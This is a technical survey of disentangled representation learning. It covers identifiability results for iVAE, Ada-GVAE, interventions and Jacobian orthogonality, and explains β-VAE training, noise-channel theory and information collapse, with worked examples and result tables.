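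In real data, the latents may depend on each other even at a given $u$, and *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out that the prior cannot represent this dependence. For example, if the square must stay inside the frame, its position can depend on its size, because a large square has less room to move than a small one. According to *I Don't Need u* (2021), the guarantee also requires an infinitely flexible decoder, an encoder family that contains the true posterior, infinite data and the global optimum of the objective. It does not cover pixels that are strictly black or white. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that it did, but they found an error in the proof after publication and withdrew the claim. Their experiments still suggest that recovery is possible in that case.

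### Pairs of images that share some factors

Neighbouring video frames usually differ in only a few factors, and early methods required knowing which ones. ML-VAE, from *Multi-Level Variational Autoencoder* (2017), learns from groups of images that share the same value of one factor, though that value is unknown. In 2020, Shu and colleagues trained GANs on pairs of images annotated with the factors that changed. Locatello, Poole and colleagues removed the need for these annotations in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020).

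The assumed generative process draws all the factors of the first image, picks a set $S$ of them to keep, and redraws the other $k$ to render the second image. The identifiability theorem for this process assumes that $k is known and fixed, the factors are independent and continuous, and the map from factors to images is smooth with a smooth inverse. It also requires that, for every factor $i$, two independent draws of $S$ have a positive probability of sharing only $i$. Any model of this form that reproduces the distribution of image pairs then matches the true factors up to order and a separate rescaling of each.

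In the example, some pairs show squares of the same size in different places, and others show squares with the same centre but different sizes. The left and right edges both move in every pair. A model that used the edges as latents and kept the left one fixed would generate pairs in which the square grows while its left side stays put, and the data contain no such pairs. The condition on $S$ matters when two factors always change together. If the square's brightness changed whenever its size did, the pairs could not be used to separate the two factors.

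The practical algorithm, Ada-GVAE, does not need to know $k$. For each pair it takes these steps:

1. Encode both images, which gives two posteriors for each latent.
2. Compute $\delta_i=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z_i\mid x_1)\,\|\,q(z_i\mid x_2))$ for every latent.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the extremes, $\tau=\tfrac12(\max_i\delta_i+\min_i\delta_i)$.
4. Treat every latent with $\delta_i<\tau$ as shared, and replace its two posteriors with their average.
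5. Decode both images from the result, and train on the sum of their two β-VAE objectives, each of which is an ELBO with its KL term multiplied by β.

Take three latents whose posteriors all have a standard deviation of 0.2. The threshold for the following pair is 4.01.

| Latent | Mean for $x_1$ | Mean for $x_2$ | $\delta_i$ in nats | Means passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.30 | 8.00 | 0.50 and 1.30 |
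| 2 | −0.40 | −0.36 | 0.02 | −0.38 for both |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 1.10 for both |

The decoder now generates both images from the same values of latents 2 and 3, so latent 1 must account for every difference between them. Ada-GVAE averages the means and the variances, as Hosoya's earlier GVAE does, so the variance in the example stays at 0.04. The ML-VAE rule instead multiplies the two densities, which halves the variance to 0.02. The product narrows further with larger groups, and *Group-disentangled Representation Learning with Weakly-Supervised Regularization* (2021) reports that both GVAE and ML-VAE are sensitive to the number of images in a group.

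The threshold is a heuristic. The algorithm always averages the latent that changed least, which is wrong if every factor changed. Locatello and colleagues write that the threshold always finds the right $k$ once the encoder is disentangled, but this cannot hold when one factor changes far more than another. If latent 3 stands for size and the square grew slightly, the algorithm erases the growth.

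Even so, the method did well in a large trial on dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB, Shapes3D and MPI3D, which compared 6,000 models trained on pairs with 9,000 unsupervised ones. The adaptive methods clearly beat the unsupervised ones, and remained competitive even when labels were used to select the best unsupervised model. Results were better when fewer factors changed. Specifying exactly which factor had changed generally improved GVAE's results, but specifying only one of several worsened them. The experimenters built the pairs from known factor values, so every pair fitted the assumed process. Frames from an ordinary video would be a harder test, because the light, the camera and several objects may all change at once.

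### Actions and interventions

A physicist cannot see a particle's mass $m$ or charge $q$, but can infer them by weighing the particle and placing it in an electric field. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (Muñoz-Gil, Poulsen Nautrup et al., 2026) builds a theory on such actions, which reveal properties without altering them. The learner receives an observation of the system and must predict the outcome of each action from as few latents as possible.

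The gravitational force $mg$ depends only on mass, and the electric force $qE$ only on charge. If the experimenter can run either experiment alone or both together, the code $(m,q)$ needs one latent for each single experiment. The code $(m,m+q)$ is not minimal because it needs two latents to predict the electric force, which is one number. If the experimenter never measures the electric force on its own, both codes are valid, and only the mass is guaranteed its own latent. In general, the latents that a set of experiments have in common separate from the rest, up to an invertible function of that group, provided that the latents range over a convex set.

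Muñoz-Gil and colleagues' network, VAIR, has two encoders. One maps the observation to the latents' means, and the other maps the action to their variances. The KL term pushes the variance of any latent not needed for an experiment towards 1, so that noise hides the latent's value. They give only a heuristic argument that training reaches a minimal representation.

The learned axes depend on the choice of experiments. For the square, measuring the centre in one experiment and the size in another would separate $p$ from $r$. But locating the left edge in one and the right edge in the other would make the edge positions the minimal code.

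Unlike these actions, interventions change the latent variables themselves. Causal representation learning assumes that the latent variables influence one another along a directed acyclic graph, and it uses data from before and after an intervention. A hard intervention removes a variable's dependence on its causes and gives it a new distribution, while a soft intervention changes how the variable depends on its causes.

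*Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions behind existing proofs that recover each variable separately through a general nonlinear mixing. Each intervention must be hard and target a single variable, and each variable needs a second, sufficiently different intervention. The samples must be independent and the number of latents known. Few laboratories could meet all six conditions at once, and video of a moving robot does not meet them all either.

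Their own theorem proves a weaker result, that all the disturbed variables can be recovered as one group. An intervention changes the gradient of the latents' log-density only along the variables it disturbs and their direct causes. The decoder's Jacobian (a table of derivatives, defined below) maps this change to the images, where it can be observed. Recovery therefore requires that no disturbed variable has a cause outside the group, and that the changes from the different interventions together span the group. At least as many interventions as variables are needed.

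If every intervention disturbs the square's position and size together, the theorem can separate that pair from other factors, such as the background colour, but it cannot determine whether to describe the pair by the square's edges or by its centre and half-side. If size also depends on the distance to the camera, and no intervention changes that distance, the first condition fails. Acartürk and colleagues report that their method still kept much of the information about the disturbed variables when they tested it on a simulated robot that violated several of the assumptions.

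### Restricting the decoder

A practitioner who has only single images must assume something about how factors affect pixels. This assumption can be stated in terms of the decoder's Jacobian. For a decoder $f$ that maps $d$ latents to $n$ pixel values, the Jacobian is the $n\times d$ matrix with entries $J_{ij}=\partial f_i/\partial z_j$. Column $j$, arranged as an image, shows how each pixel responds to a small change in latent $j$.

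Blur the square's outline slightly so that these derivatives exist. The column for $p$ is positive along the right edge, where black pixels turn white, and negative along the left edge. The column for $r$ is positive along all four edges. In their inner product the right edge contributes a positive amount, the left edge cancels it, and the top and bottom add nothing, so the columns are orthogonal. Their squared lengths are proportional to the length of outline that moves, $4r$ for $p$ and $8r$ for $r$:

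$$J^\top J\;\propto\;\begin{pmatrix}4r&0\\0&8r\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the rival code, the column for the right edge is half the sum of these two columns, and the column for the left edge is half their difference. The inner product of the two edge columns is proportional to $(4r-8r)/4=-r$. Because this is not zero, requiring orthogonal columns does exclude the rival code in this case.

A stronger requirement is local isometry, under which $J^\top J$ is the same multiple of the identity everywhere. Equal small steps in latent space then produce changes of equal size in the image, whatever the direction or starting point. Daniella Horan, Eitan Richardson and Yair Weiss combined this requirement with ICA in 2021. If two such decoders generate the same images, their latents can differ only by a rotation, reflection or shift (and perhaps an overall scale), because both preserve the same distances.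 Linear ICA then finds the rotation if the factors are independent and at most one is normal. A square of fixed size that moves sideways meets the requirement, but the growing square does not, because growing a large square by one step changes more pixels than growing a small one.

Independent mechanism analysis, which Luigi Gresele and colleagues proposed in 2021, asks only that the columns be orthogonal, on the grounds that each factor should act on the data through a mechanism of its own. Their penalty is the average over the data of

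$$\sum_j\log\left\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}\right\|-\tfrac12\log\det(J^\top J).$$

It equals zero when the columns are orthogonal and is positive otherwise. For two columns at an angle $\theta$, it is $-\log\sin\theta$, or about 0.06 nats for the square's edges. Gresele's group showed that the condition excludes certain known false solutions of nonlinear ICA, but did not prove that it excludes all false solutions.

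*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) proves that, given orthogonal columns and some technical conditions, single images are enough to identify the factors up to their order and a separate rescaling of each. This holds if the factors are independent and at most one is normally distributed. It also holds even if the factors depend on each other, as long as their ranges are bounded and every combination of values can occur.

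The proof compares two decoders, $f$ and $g$, that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same images. The map from the latents of $g$ to those of $f$ has the Jacobian

$$J_h=D_f^{-1}\,R\,D_g,$$

where $D_f$ and $D_g$ are diagonal and $R$ is orthogonal. If every combination of values is possible, both sets of latents fill a box once each axis has a suitable scale. A smooth map from one box onto another takes faces to faces and edges to edges, which forces $R$ to be a reordering with possible sign changes along every edge. To carry this into the interior, Simon and colleagues assume that the decoders are real-analytic, so that their behaviour near one point fixes them everywhere. They also assume that $R$ cannot vary when several latents change together unless it already varies when one of them changes alone.

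Their example of a ball on a field shows why orthogonality is not enough. Horizontal and vertical position have orthogonal effects, but so do distance from a corner and angle. On a rectangular field, only horizontal and vertical position can take every combination of values, while on a field shaped like a slice of a ring, only distance and angle can.

They tested the theory on 720 normalizing flows, invertible networks that compute exact likelihoods, with three, six or nine synthetic factors. Models with and without an orthogonality penalty fitted the data equally well, but only those with the penalty came close to the true factors, whether or not the factors were independent. They also tested a β-VAE. Its usual posterior has independent coordinates, which nudges the decoder towards orthogonal columns. When they used a more flexible posterior instead, the DCI disentanglement score on Shapes3D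 fell from 0.53 to 0.18.

Simon and colleagues say that these findings challenge the impossibility result, although their proof covers only a restricted class of decoders. They also define meaningful factors as orthogonal rather than treating orthogonality as a property to check in a data set, so the guarantee covers factors with orthogonal effects even if those are not the factors a user wants. Orthogonality fails even in dSprites, where moving a tilted ellipse right and moving it up change overlapping parts of its outline, and their contributions to the inner product do not cancel. A growing square that must stay inside the frame violates the assumptions of both versions of the guarantee, because its size limits the positions it can take.

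### Restricting the prior

The remaining option is to make an assumption about the distribution of the factors. Suppose that nobody recorded which session each picture in the iVAE example came from. The factors then follow a mixture of two normal distributions, one round and one stretched along $p$. Replacing $p$ and $r$ with the edges would tilt the stretched cluster, so a prior that requires independent coordinates within each cluster still rules out the edges.

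Kivva and colleagues developed this idea in 2022 for piecewise linear decoders, which include ReLU networks. They needed the decoder to be one-to-one, at least over part of the data. Wu drops that requirement and ranks the guarantees by strength. The weakest recovers the distribution of the latents up to a linear map and a shift, and a stronger one recovers the decoder up to the same map. If coordinates are independent within clusters, the map reduces to reordering, rescaling and shifting. The decoder has to be one-to-one only for recovering the latents of an individual image.

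Two clusters are usually enough, whereas iVAE needs more than $2d$ recorded values of $u$ for $d$ normal latents. But the decoder's linear pieces must meet in a sufficiently varied way, and no two combinations of piece and cluster may produce the same normal distribution in the data. Wu states the theorem for data with as many observed values as latents, so it does not directly apply to images, which have thousands of pixels. For the square, the method fails if every cluster is round, because turning the axes by 45 degrees then leaves the clusters' shapes unchanged.

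### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

Two training runs that end in the same representation may both be wrong. If every run on the square returned its edges, the result would be perfectly reproducible and still entangled. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, give the two properties separate names. Let $f_\theta$ and $f_{\theta'}$ be the encoders from any two optimal runs, $u$ the map from an image to its true factors (not the auxiliary variable of iVAE), and $h$ a harmless transformation such as a reordering. Then

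$$\|f_\theta-h\circ f_{\theta'}\|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{(statistical)},\qquad \|h\circ f_\theta-u\|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{(structural)}.$$

Researchers can check statistical identifiability by training the model twice. Structural identifiability involves $u$, so without labels it always depends on an assumption about the data.

The theorem on agreement between runs relies on approximate isometry. If two autoencoders learn the same reconstructions and both decoders roughly preserve distances, then distances between codes are roughly the same in both, so the codes can differ only by a rotation, reflection or shift, plus a small error. When the decoders stretch or shrink distances by a factor of at most $B$, the error is at most $c\sqrt{B^2-1}\,\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the diameter of the latent space and $c$ depends on its dimension. ICA removes the rotation. Recovering the true factors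 also requires assuming that the factors are independent and non-normal, that reconstruction is perfect, and that the process that generated the images roughly preserves distances.

This bound loosens quickly in the square example. If $r$ ranges from 0.1 to 0.4, the largest squares respond twice as strongly to a step as the smallest. Even if we choose the best scale for position and size separately, $B$ is $\sqrt2$, and the bound allows an error of $c$ times the diameter of the whole latent space.

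The resulting method trains an ordinary autoencoder, with no prior or KL term, and applies linear ICA to its latents. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights, is meant to limit how much the decoder stretches distances. Nelson and colleagues trained 60 pairs of small autoencoders on handwritten digits and found that the latents in a pair agreed more when the decoders came closer to preserving distances. In larger pretrained networks, ICA removed part of the disagreement between runs. It achieved 25% of the improvement available from the best possible rotation for two copies of the language model Pythia-160M, and 40% for two ResNet-18 image classifiers.

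The disentanglement experiments used four image sets, including Falcor3D (renderings of a living room) and Isaac3D (renderings of a kitchen). The scores below measure how close each latent comes to encoding only one factor, with a maximum of 1.

| Model | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Autoencoder with ICA | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
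| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| QLAE | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

ICA nearly doubled the autoencoder's score on Falcor3D, more than doubled it on Shapes3D, and made almost no difference on MPI3D, the only set of real photographs. QLAE, an autoencoder whose latents can take only a few discrete values, scored higher than the recipe on all four sets, although Nelson and colleagues describe the recipe as state of the art. The ICA scores come from three runs each and vary a good deal, with a standard error of 0.17 on Isaac3D. The experimenters also used the true factors to choose which trained models to report, so a user without labels might do worse.

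A second application used OpenPhenom, a large network trained on microscope images of cells. Differences between laboratory plates can hide the effect of switching off a gene. A classifier trained on some plates had to recognise treated cells on others, and was scored on the probability that it ranked a treated sample above an untreated one. For the gene EIF3H, the score was 0.682 with the raw latents, 0.724 after PCA had made them uncorrelated with equal variances, and 0.749 after ICA. Replacing ICA with a random rotation gave 0.725, so the choice of axes mattered. For PLK1, the gain from ICA was only 0.004. The experiment tests only whether the axes are useful, because nobody knows the true factors behind these images and the axes can't be checked against them.

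### From available information to a method

In the table, "each factor" allows for a change of order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling.

| Available information | Method | What it recovers | A way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A time, class or place for every image | iVAE | Each factor | Factors depend on each other within a class |
| Pairs that differ in a few unknown factors | Ada-GVAE | Each factor | Two factors always change together |
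| Pairs or groups with exact notes on what they share | GVAE or ML-VAE | The factors in the notes | The notes miss a change |
| Measurements that depend on different properties | VAIR | Groups of properties that measurements have in common | No measurement isolates the wanted property |
| Data from before and after interventions | Causal representation learning | Single variables under strict conditions, otherwise groups | A disturbed variable has a cause outside the group |
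| Single images that show every combination of factors | Orthogonality penalty on the Jacobian | Each factor | Two factors change the same pixels without cancelling |
| Single images whose factors form clusters | Mixture prior with a piecewise linear decoder | Each factor, up to order, scale and shift | All the clusters are round |
| Single images with independent, non-normal factors and nearly constant pixel response | Autoencoder followed by ICA | Each factor approximately, up to order and sign | Steps of equal size change some images far more than others |

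## Training a β-VAE

The β-VAE trains on single images and changes only one number in the VAE's objective. It has no explicit rule for choosing the latent axes, yet they often align with the factors of variation in simple image datasets. Much of the research since 2017 has tried to explain this alignment and reduce the blur in the images the model produces.

### From a cap on the KL divergence to a weight

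Higgins and colleagues start from the constrained problem of reconstructing the images as well as possible while keeping the KL divergence from posterior to prior below a cap $\kappa$.

$$\max_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z\mid x)}[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z))<\kappa,$$

where the reconstruction term is averaged over the data. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to move it into the objective with a multiplier $\beta\ge0$:

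$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z\mid x)}[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)]-\beta\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z))-\kappa\big).$$

For a fixed β, the term $\beta\kappa$ is a constant and has no effect on training. Dropping it leaves the β-VAE objective:

$$\mathcal L_\beta=\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z\mid x)}[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

At $\beta=1$, this objective is the ELBO. For larger $\beta$, it is still a lower bound on the log-probability of the data, but a looser one.

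In the constrained problem, the multiplier β is the rate at which the best possible reconstruction log-likelihood improves as the cap loosens. With $\beta=4$, an extra nat of KL divergence improves the objective only if it raises the reconstruction log-likelihood by more than 4 nats. In practice, the user chooses β, which determines the cap. Higgins and colleagues could not give a formula for the best β because it depends on the data and the architecture.

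The hypothesis behind β-VAE is that tightly limiting the information in the latent code forces the model to find the most efficient description of the images, and that pressure towards a prior with independent coordinates makes this description disentangled. The argument about the prior is incomplete, because a standard normal prior does not favour one set of axes over a rotated set.

### One training step

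Each update of the two networks takes four steps:

1. Encode a batch of images and draw a latent vector $z$ for each with the reparameterisation trick.
2. Decode $z$ and add up the log-likelihood over all pixels.
3. Compute the KL divergence of each latent and add these up too.
4. Multiply the KL total by β, subtract the log-likelihood, average over the batch, and take a gradient step that lowers the result.

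For a latent with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.2, the closed form in step 3 gives

$$\tfrac12\big(1.5^2+0.2^2-1-\ln0.2^2\big)=\tfrac12(2.25+0.04-1+3.22)\approx2.25\text{ nats}.$$

Half of this KL divergence comes from the mean's distance from zero and half from the narrowness of the posterior. At $\beta=4$, the latent adds 9 to the loss for this image. If it adds about as much for other images, using it reduces the average loss only when it improves their log-likelihood by more than 9 nats on average.

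Step 2 is a common source of error. If a programmer averages the log-likelihood over the 4,096 pixels of a 64 × 64 image instead of summing it, setting β to 1 has the same effect as setting it to 4,096 with the sum. To compare settings across data sets, Higgins and colleagues multiply β by the number of latents and divide it by the number of pixel values. The last column of the table below applies this rule to the values they used.

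| Images | β | Latents | Normalised β |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 250 | 32 | 0.65 |
| Rendered faces | 20 | 32 | 0.16 |
| Rendered chairs | 5 | 32 | 0.04 |
| dSprites | 4 | 10 | 0.01 |

Even after normalisation, the β values differ by a factor of more than 60 across datasets, so a β that works on one dataset can't be reliably reused on another. CelebA also uses a different decoder from the others, which outputs a normal distribution for each pixel value, so the effect of a given β depends on the variance of that distribution.

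### What the 2017 experiments found

On the chairs, the β-VAE learned separate latents for viewing angle, width and leg style. On CelebA, it learned latents for skin colour, image saturation and a mixture of age and gender, but unlike InfoGAN, it did not cleanly isolate sunglasses.

Higgins and colleagues compared models numerically on dSprites. Their score is the accuracy of a linear classifier that uses the latents of a set of image pairs to identify which factor the two images in each pair share. This test used four of the five factors, leaving out shape, so guessing gives 25%. A second test measured how accurately a linear classifier could read the value of each of the five factors from the latents. One of the models compared, DC-IGN, is an earlier network that trains with partial supervision.

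| Representation | Which factor is shared (%) | Value of each factor, average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DC-IGN | 99.3 | 40.0 |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 99.2 | 43.0 |
| PCA, 10 components | 84.9 | 41.3 |
| InfoGAN | 73.5 | 28.6 |
| VAE | 61.6 | 21.8 |
| Raw pixels | 45.8 | not tested |
| Untrained VAE | 44.1 | 20.4 |
| ICA, 10 components | 42.0 | 30.5 |

The β-VAE matched the supervised competitor without using any labels, and it scored much higher than the ordinary VAE. But the first column overstates how well every method typically performs. The experimenters trained ten copies of each model, scored each copy three times and discarded the lower half of the thirty scores to remove failed runs. The 99.2% therefore describes only the better runs, and a user without labels would not know which runs those were.

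The β-VAE's lead over PCA is also much smaller in the second column. PCA scored about 60% on each position coordinate, compared with about 50% for the β-VAE, but 6% on rotation, compared with 20%. In the β-VAE that Higgins and colleagues examined closely, two latents followed position, one followed scale and two followed rotation, roughly as the cosine and sine of the angle.

They also thinned out the data, keeping only some of the positions, sizes and angles so that neighbouring images differed more, and the score fell. Having fewer training images cannot fully explain the drop, because the model still disentangled a subset with about 55% of the images and the original small steps between them. The β-VAE appears to depend on the images forming a nearly continuous family.

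### Latents as noisy channels

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) offers an explanation for this dependence by treating each latent as a noisy channel. The encoder sends the mean $\mu_j$, sampling adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma_j$, and the decoder reconstructs the image from the result. The average KL divergence is an upper limit on the information the channels transmit.

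Under a tight limit, the posteriors of different images overlap, and the decoder sometimes reconstructs one image as another. This adds the least reconstruction error when the two images look alike, so training tends to place similar images near each other in latent space. Burgess and colleagues illustrated this with images of a blurred dot in different positions. An ordinary VAE spread the dot's two coordinates over four latents, and small steps in latent space sometimes made the dot jump or appear twice. With $\beta=150$, the model used two latents and the dot moved smoothly.

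Smoothness does not determine the directions of the latent axes, since rotating the latents keeps neighbours together. Burgess and colleagues propose that the axes are determined because it is worth encoding different amounts of information about each factor. In dSprites, drawing a shape a few pixels from its true position greatly lowers the likelihood, while drawing it at a slightly wrong angle lowers it much less. A model with little capacity should therefore use it to encode position.

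They measured the order with a simplified model that received the true factors instead of an image. The model could adjust only the scale and noise level of each factor before a decoder drew the image. During training, they raised the total KL divergence steadily from 0.5 to 25 nats and watched which factors appeared in the reconstructions.

| Total KL divergence | Factors that the reconstructions show |
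|---|---|
| 3.1 nats | position |
| 7.3 nats | position, scale |
| 15.4 nats | position, scale, shape |
| 23.8 nats | position, scale, shape, rotation |

The later figures exceed the 13.5 nats (19.49 bits) needed to specify a dSprites image exactly. This is possible because the KL divergence is an upper bound on the information the latent code carries about the image.

In this argument, factors align with the latent axes because the encoder has a separate noise level for each latent. The model can therefore encode position more precisely than scale only by putting them in different latents. The experiment supports the premise that factors differ in how useful they are to encode, but it cannot show that a β-VAE would separate them, because the model was given factors that were already separate. Horizontal and vertical position also received equal capacity throughout the experiment, so a difference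 in usefulness cannot explain why those two would be separated.

### Raising the capacity during training

If factors become worth encoding one after another, it may help to admit them one after another. Burgess and colleagues replace the fixed price with a target $C$ for the KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z\mid x)}[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)]-\gamma\,\big|D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z))-C\big|.$$

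They set $\gamma=1000$, which keeps the divergence close to the target $C$. When the divergence is above $C$, the term acts like a β of 1,000, and when it is below $C$, the gradient pushes it up. On dSprites they raised $C$ from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps, and on CelebA they raised it to 50 nats.

On a coloured version of dSprites, this schedule gave separate latents for both coordinates, size, shape, rotation and colour, though colour was spread over three latents. The reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals. A fixed high β usually forces a choice between separate latents and accurate reconstructions. The evidence consists of latent traversals, without scores or a count of failed runs. The user must also choose a final capacity, which is no easier to guess than β for an unfamiliar data set.

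### Why separate noise levels favour orthogonal directions

In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019) turned the idea about noise levels into a theorem. They first showed that if the encoder could output any normal distribution, rotating the latents and undoing the rotation in the decoder would leave the ELBO unchanged. But the usual encoder outputs a posterior with a diagonal covariance matrix, so its coordinates are independent. If the variances differ, rotating the posterior makes its coordinates correlated, which the encoder cannot represent, so the rotation affects the ELBO. The title says "by accident" because designers chose diagonal matrices to save computation.

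To see which rotation wins, consider a small region around one image, where the decoder is nearly linear. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the columns of its Jacobian for two latents. Sampling noise then adds an average squared error of

$$\sigma_1^2\|J_1\|^2+\sigma_2^2\|J_2\|^2.$$

For latents with little noise, a fixed KL budget fixes the product $\sigma_1\sigma_2$. The error is then smallest when its two terms are equal, and this minimum is $2\,\|J_1\|\,\|J_2\|\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$. The best rotation of the latents therefore minimizes the product of the column lengths, $\|J_1\|\,\|J_2\|$. Rotation does not change the area of the parallelogram spanned by the columns. The product of the lengths is at least this area, and equals it only when the columns are orthogonal, so the best rotation makes them orthogonal.

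The effect is small for the growing square of the previous section. Up to a common factor, the columns for its centre and half-side have squared lengths of $4r$ and $8r$. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives the code of left and right edges, whose columns have squared lengths of $6r$ each. For the same reconstruction error, the edge code needs $\tfrac12\ln(36/32)\approx0.06$ nats more, which equals its penalty under independent mechanism analysis. At $\beta=4$ this adds 0.24 to the loss, compared with the 9 that a single latent added above. In Rolínek's own example, where one latent affects the output far more than the other, a turn of 45 degrees more than doubles the error.

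The theorem assumes that every latent is either precise or ignored by the decoder. Rolínek and colleagues checked this on dSprites and found that the simplified KL term was within 3% of the true one for more than 90% of training. They also trained a β-VAE whose encoder could output a full covariance matrix. On a disentanglement score from 0 to 1, the usual β-VAE reached 0.33 on dSprites, compared with 0.12 for the full-covariance version and 0.09 for a plain autoencoder. The Jacobian's columns were also much closer to orthogonal in the usual version. Simon and colleagues later got a consistent result when they tested a more flexible posterior on Shapes3D.

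### The linear case in numbers

For a linear decoder the answer is exact, and Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, uses it to introduce the general theory. Suppose that the data are normal with mean zero and that the decoder outputs $Dz$ plus noise of fixed variance $s^2$. Dividing the β-VAE objective by β gives, apart from a constant,

$$-\frac{1}{2\beta s^2}\,\mathbb{E}\|x-Dz\|^2-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

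This is the objective of an ordinary VAE with noise variance $\beta s^2$. A high β therefore has the same effect as assuming that the data are noisier than they are.

The best decoder with a diagonal posterior aligns each latent with one principal direction of the data, as in PCA. If the data's variance λ along that direction exceeds $\beta s^2$, the decoder's column for that latent has length $\sqrt{\lambda-\beta s^2}$. Otherwise the column is zero and the reconstruction omits that direction. For each direction the decoder keeps, the posterior variance is $\beta s^2/\lambda$, the average KL divergence is $\tfrac12\ln(\lambda/\beta s^2)$, and the reconstruction from the posterior mean recovers a fraction $1-\beta s^2/\lambda$ of each data point's deviation from the average along it.

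With $s^2=1$ and three directions of variance 9, 3 and 0.5, the results are:

| Variance λ | KL at β = 1 | Deviation recovered | KL at β = 4 | Deviation recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.10 nats | 89% | 0.41 nats | 56% |
| 3 | 0.55 nats | 67% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 4 removes the second direction and pulls reconstructions along the first towards the average. This is the linear equivalent of a blurry image that lacks one factor of variation. Raising $\beta$ to 9 removes the remaining direction too.

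The example also shows two limits of the explanation. If two directions both have variance 9, their latents have the same posterior variance, so the posterior stays diagonal when the two latents are rotated. Every rotation of the pair scores equally well, as in linear ICA with two normal sources. If the factors change the data in directions that are not orthogonal, the latents follow the principal directions, which mix the factors.

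Horizontal and vertical position in dSprites are close to the equal case, but Higgins and colleagues' β-VAE still aligned its latents with them. They say such alignment is very common but not guaranteed. Simon and colleagues' theorem for orthogonal decoders may partly explain it, because dSprites contains every combination of the two positions.

### From the decoder to the distribution of images

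Orthogonal columns are a property of the network. Allen asks what they imply for the images that the network generates. Let $g$ be the decoder and $\ell_i(z)$ the length of the $i$-th column of its Jacobian, which measures how far the image moves per unit of latent $i$. If the columns are orthogonal, the density of the generated images on the surface that they form is

$$p(g(z))=\prod_i\frac{p(z_i)}{\ell_i(z)}.$$

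A long column spreads the images out, which lowers their density. This product describes independent components only if its $i$-th term depends on $z_i$ alone, so $\ell_i$ must not change with any other latent. Allen defines disentanglement as a factorisation of this kind, with one latent for each component, and proves that it occurs exactly when both conditions hold. The distribution of the images then determines the components up to order and sign, provided that a measure of the density's curvature differs between directions.

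This definition is narrower than the usual one. The growing square meets the first condition when the latents are centre and half-side, but it fails the second because the length of the column for position depends on size. The code is therefore not disentangled under Allen's definition, although each latent corresponds to exactly one factor that a user would want.

The connection to VAEs is an equation for the best normal posterior, whose covariance $\Sigma_x$ satisfies

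$$\Sigma_x^{-1}=I+\frac{1}{\beta s^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[J^\top J-(x-g(z))^\top H\big].$$

Here $H$ contains the decoder's second derivatives. A diagonal matrix can be the best choice only if the average on the right is also diagonal. This encourages $J^\top J$ to be diagonal, meaning that the columns of $J$ are orthogonal, but does not force it to be diagonal at every point, because off-diagonal entries can cancel or average out. Allen considers this a likely reason why VAEs disentangle on some runs and fail on others. A higher β widens the posteriors, so each average covers a larger region and overlaps more with its neighbours. In five runs per setting on dSprites, disentanglement generally rose with β for diagonal posteriors but showed no clear trend for full ones.

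### Collapse at high β

Raising β also removes information from the latent code. Higgins and colleagues observed blurred reconstructions and the loss of factors that change few pixels. Their disentanglement score rose and then fell as β increased. The codes were entangled at both extremes, and at high β the latents could no longer represent all the factors separately.

Vu, Wan and Wei (2026) prove in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* that if a linear model also learns its decoder noise, training at any β above 1 drives the information in every latent to zero. This can happen because, in a direction that the model keeps, the average squared error of a reconstruction from sampled latents is $\beta s^2$. If the model then adjusts its noise variance to match this error, $s^2$ becomes $\beta s^2$ and the threshold for keeping a direction rises to $\beta^2s^2$.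 In the example above, with $\beta=4$ and a variance of 9, the noise variance grows from 1 to 4 and the threshold from 4 to 16, so the direction disappears. Practitioners who combine a high β with learned noise should expect this problem.

Vu and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on dSprites, Shapes3D and the photographs of MPI3D, with β between 1 and 256 and ten runs per setting. Two standard disentanglement scores peaked at intermediate values of β and then declined, most severely on MPI3D. The decline was gradual, unlike the sudden collapse in the theorem. The theorem does not directly apply to these networks because they modelled each pixel as black or white with some probability and so had no noise variance to learn.

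Their remedy adds the squared reconstruction error to the loss with its own weight $w$. They trained each model for 150,000 steps without the extra term, then 50,000 steps with it. At high β, the second phase improved both the reconstructions and the scores.

For a linear decoder with fixed noise, however, the new term only does what a smaller β would do. It lowers the threshold from $\beta s^2$ to $\beta s^2/(1+2ws^2)$. With $\beta=4$ and $s^2=w=1$, the threshold falls from 4 to 1.33, and the model again encodes the direction with variance 3. The benefit may therefore come largely from applying strong pressure first and weaker pressure later. Allen's experiments are consistent with this. Reducing β from 1 to 0.001 during training on dSprites gave sharp images and good disentanglement, while holding β constant at either value sacrificed one or the other.

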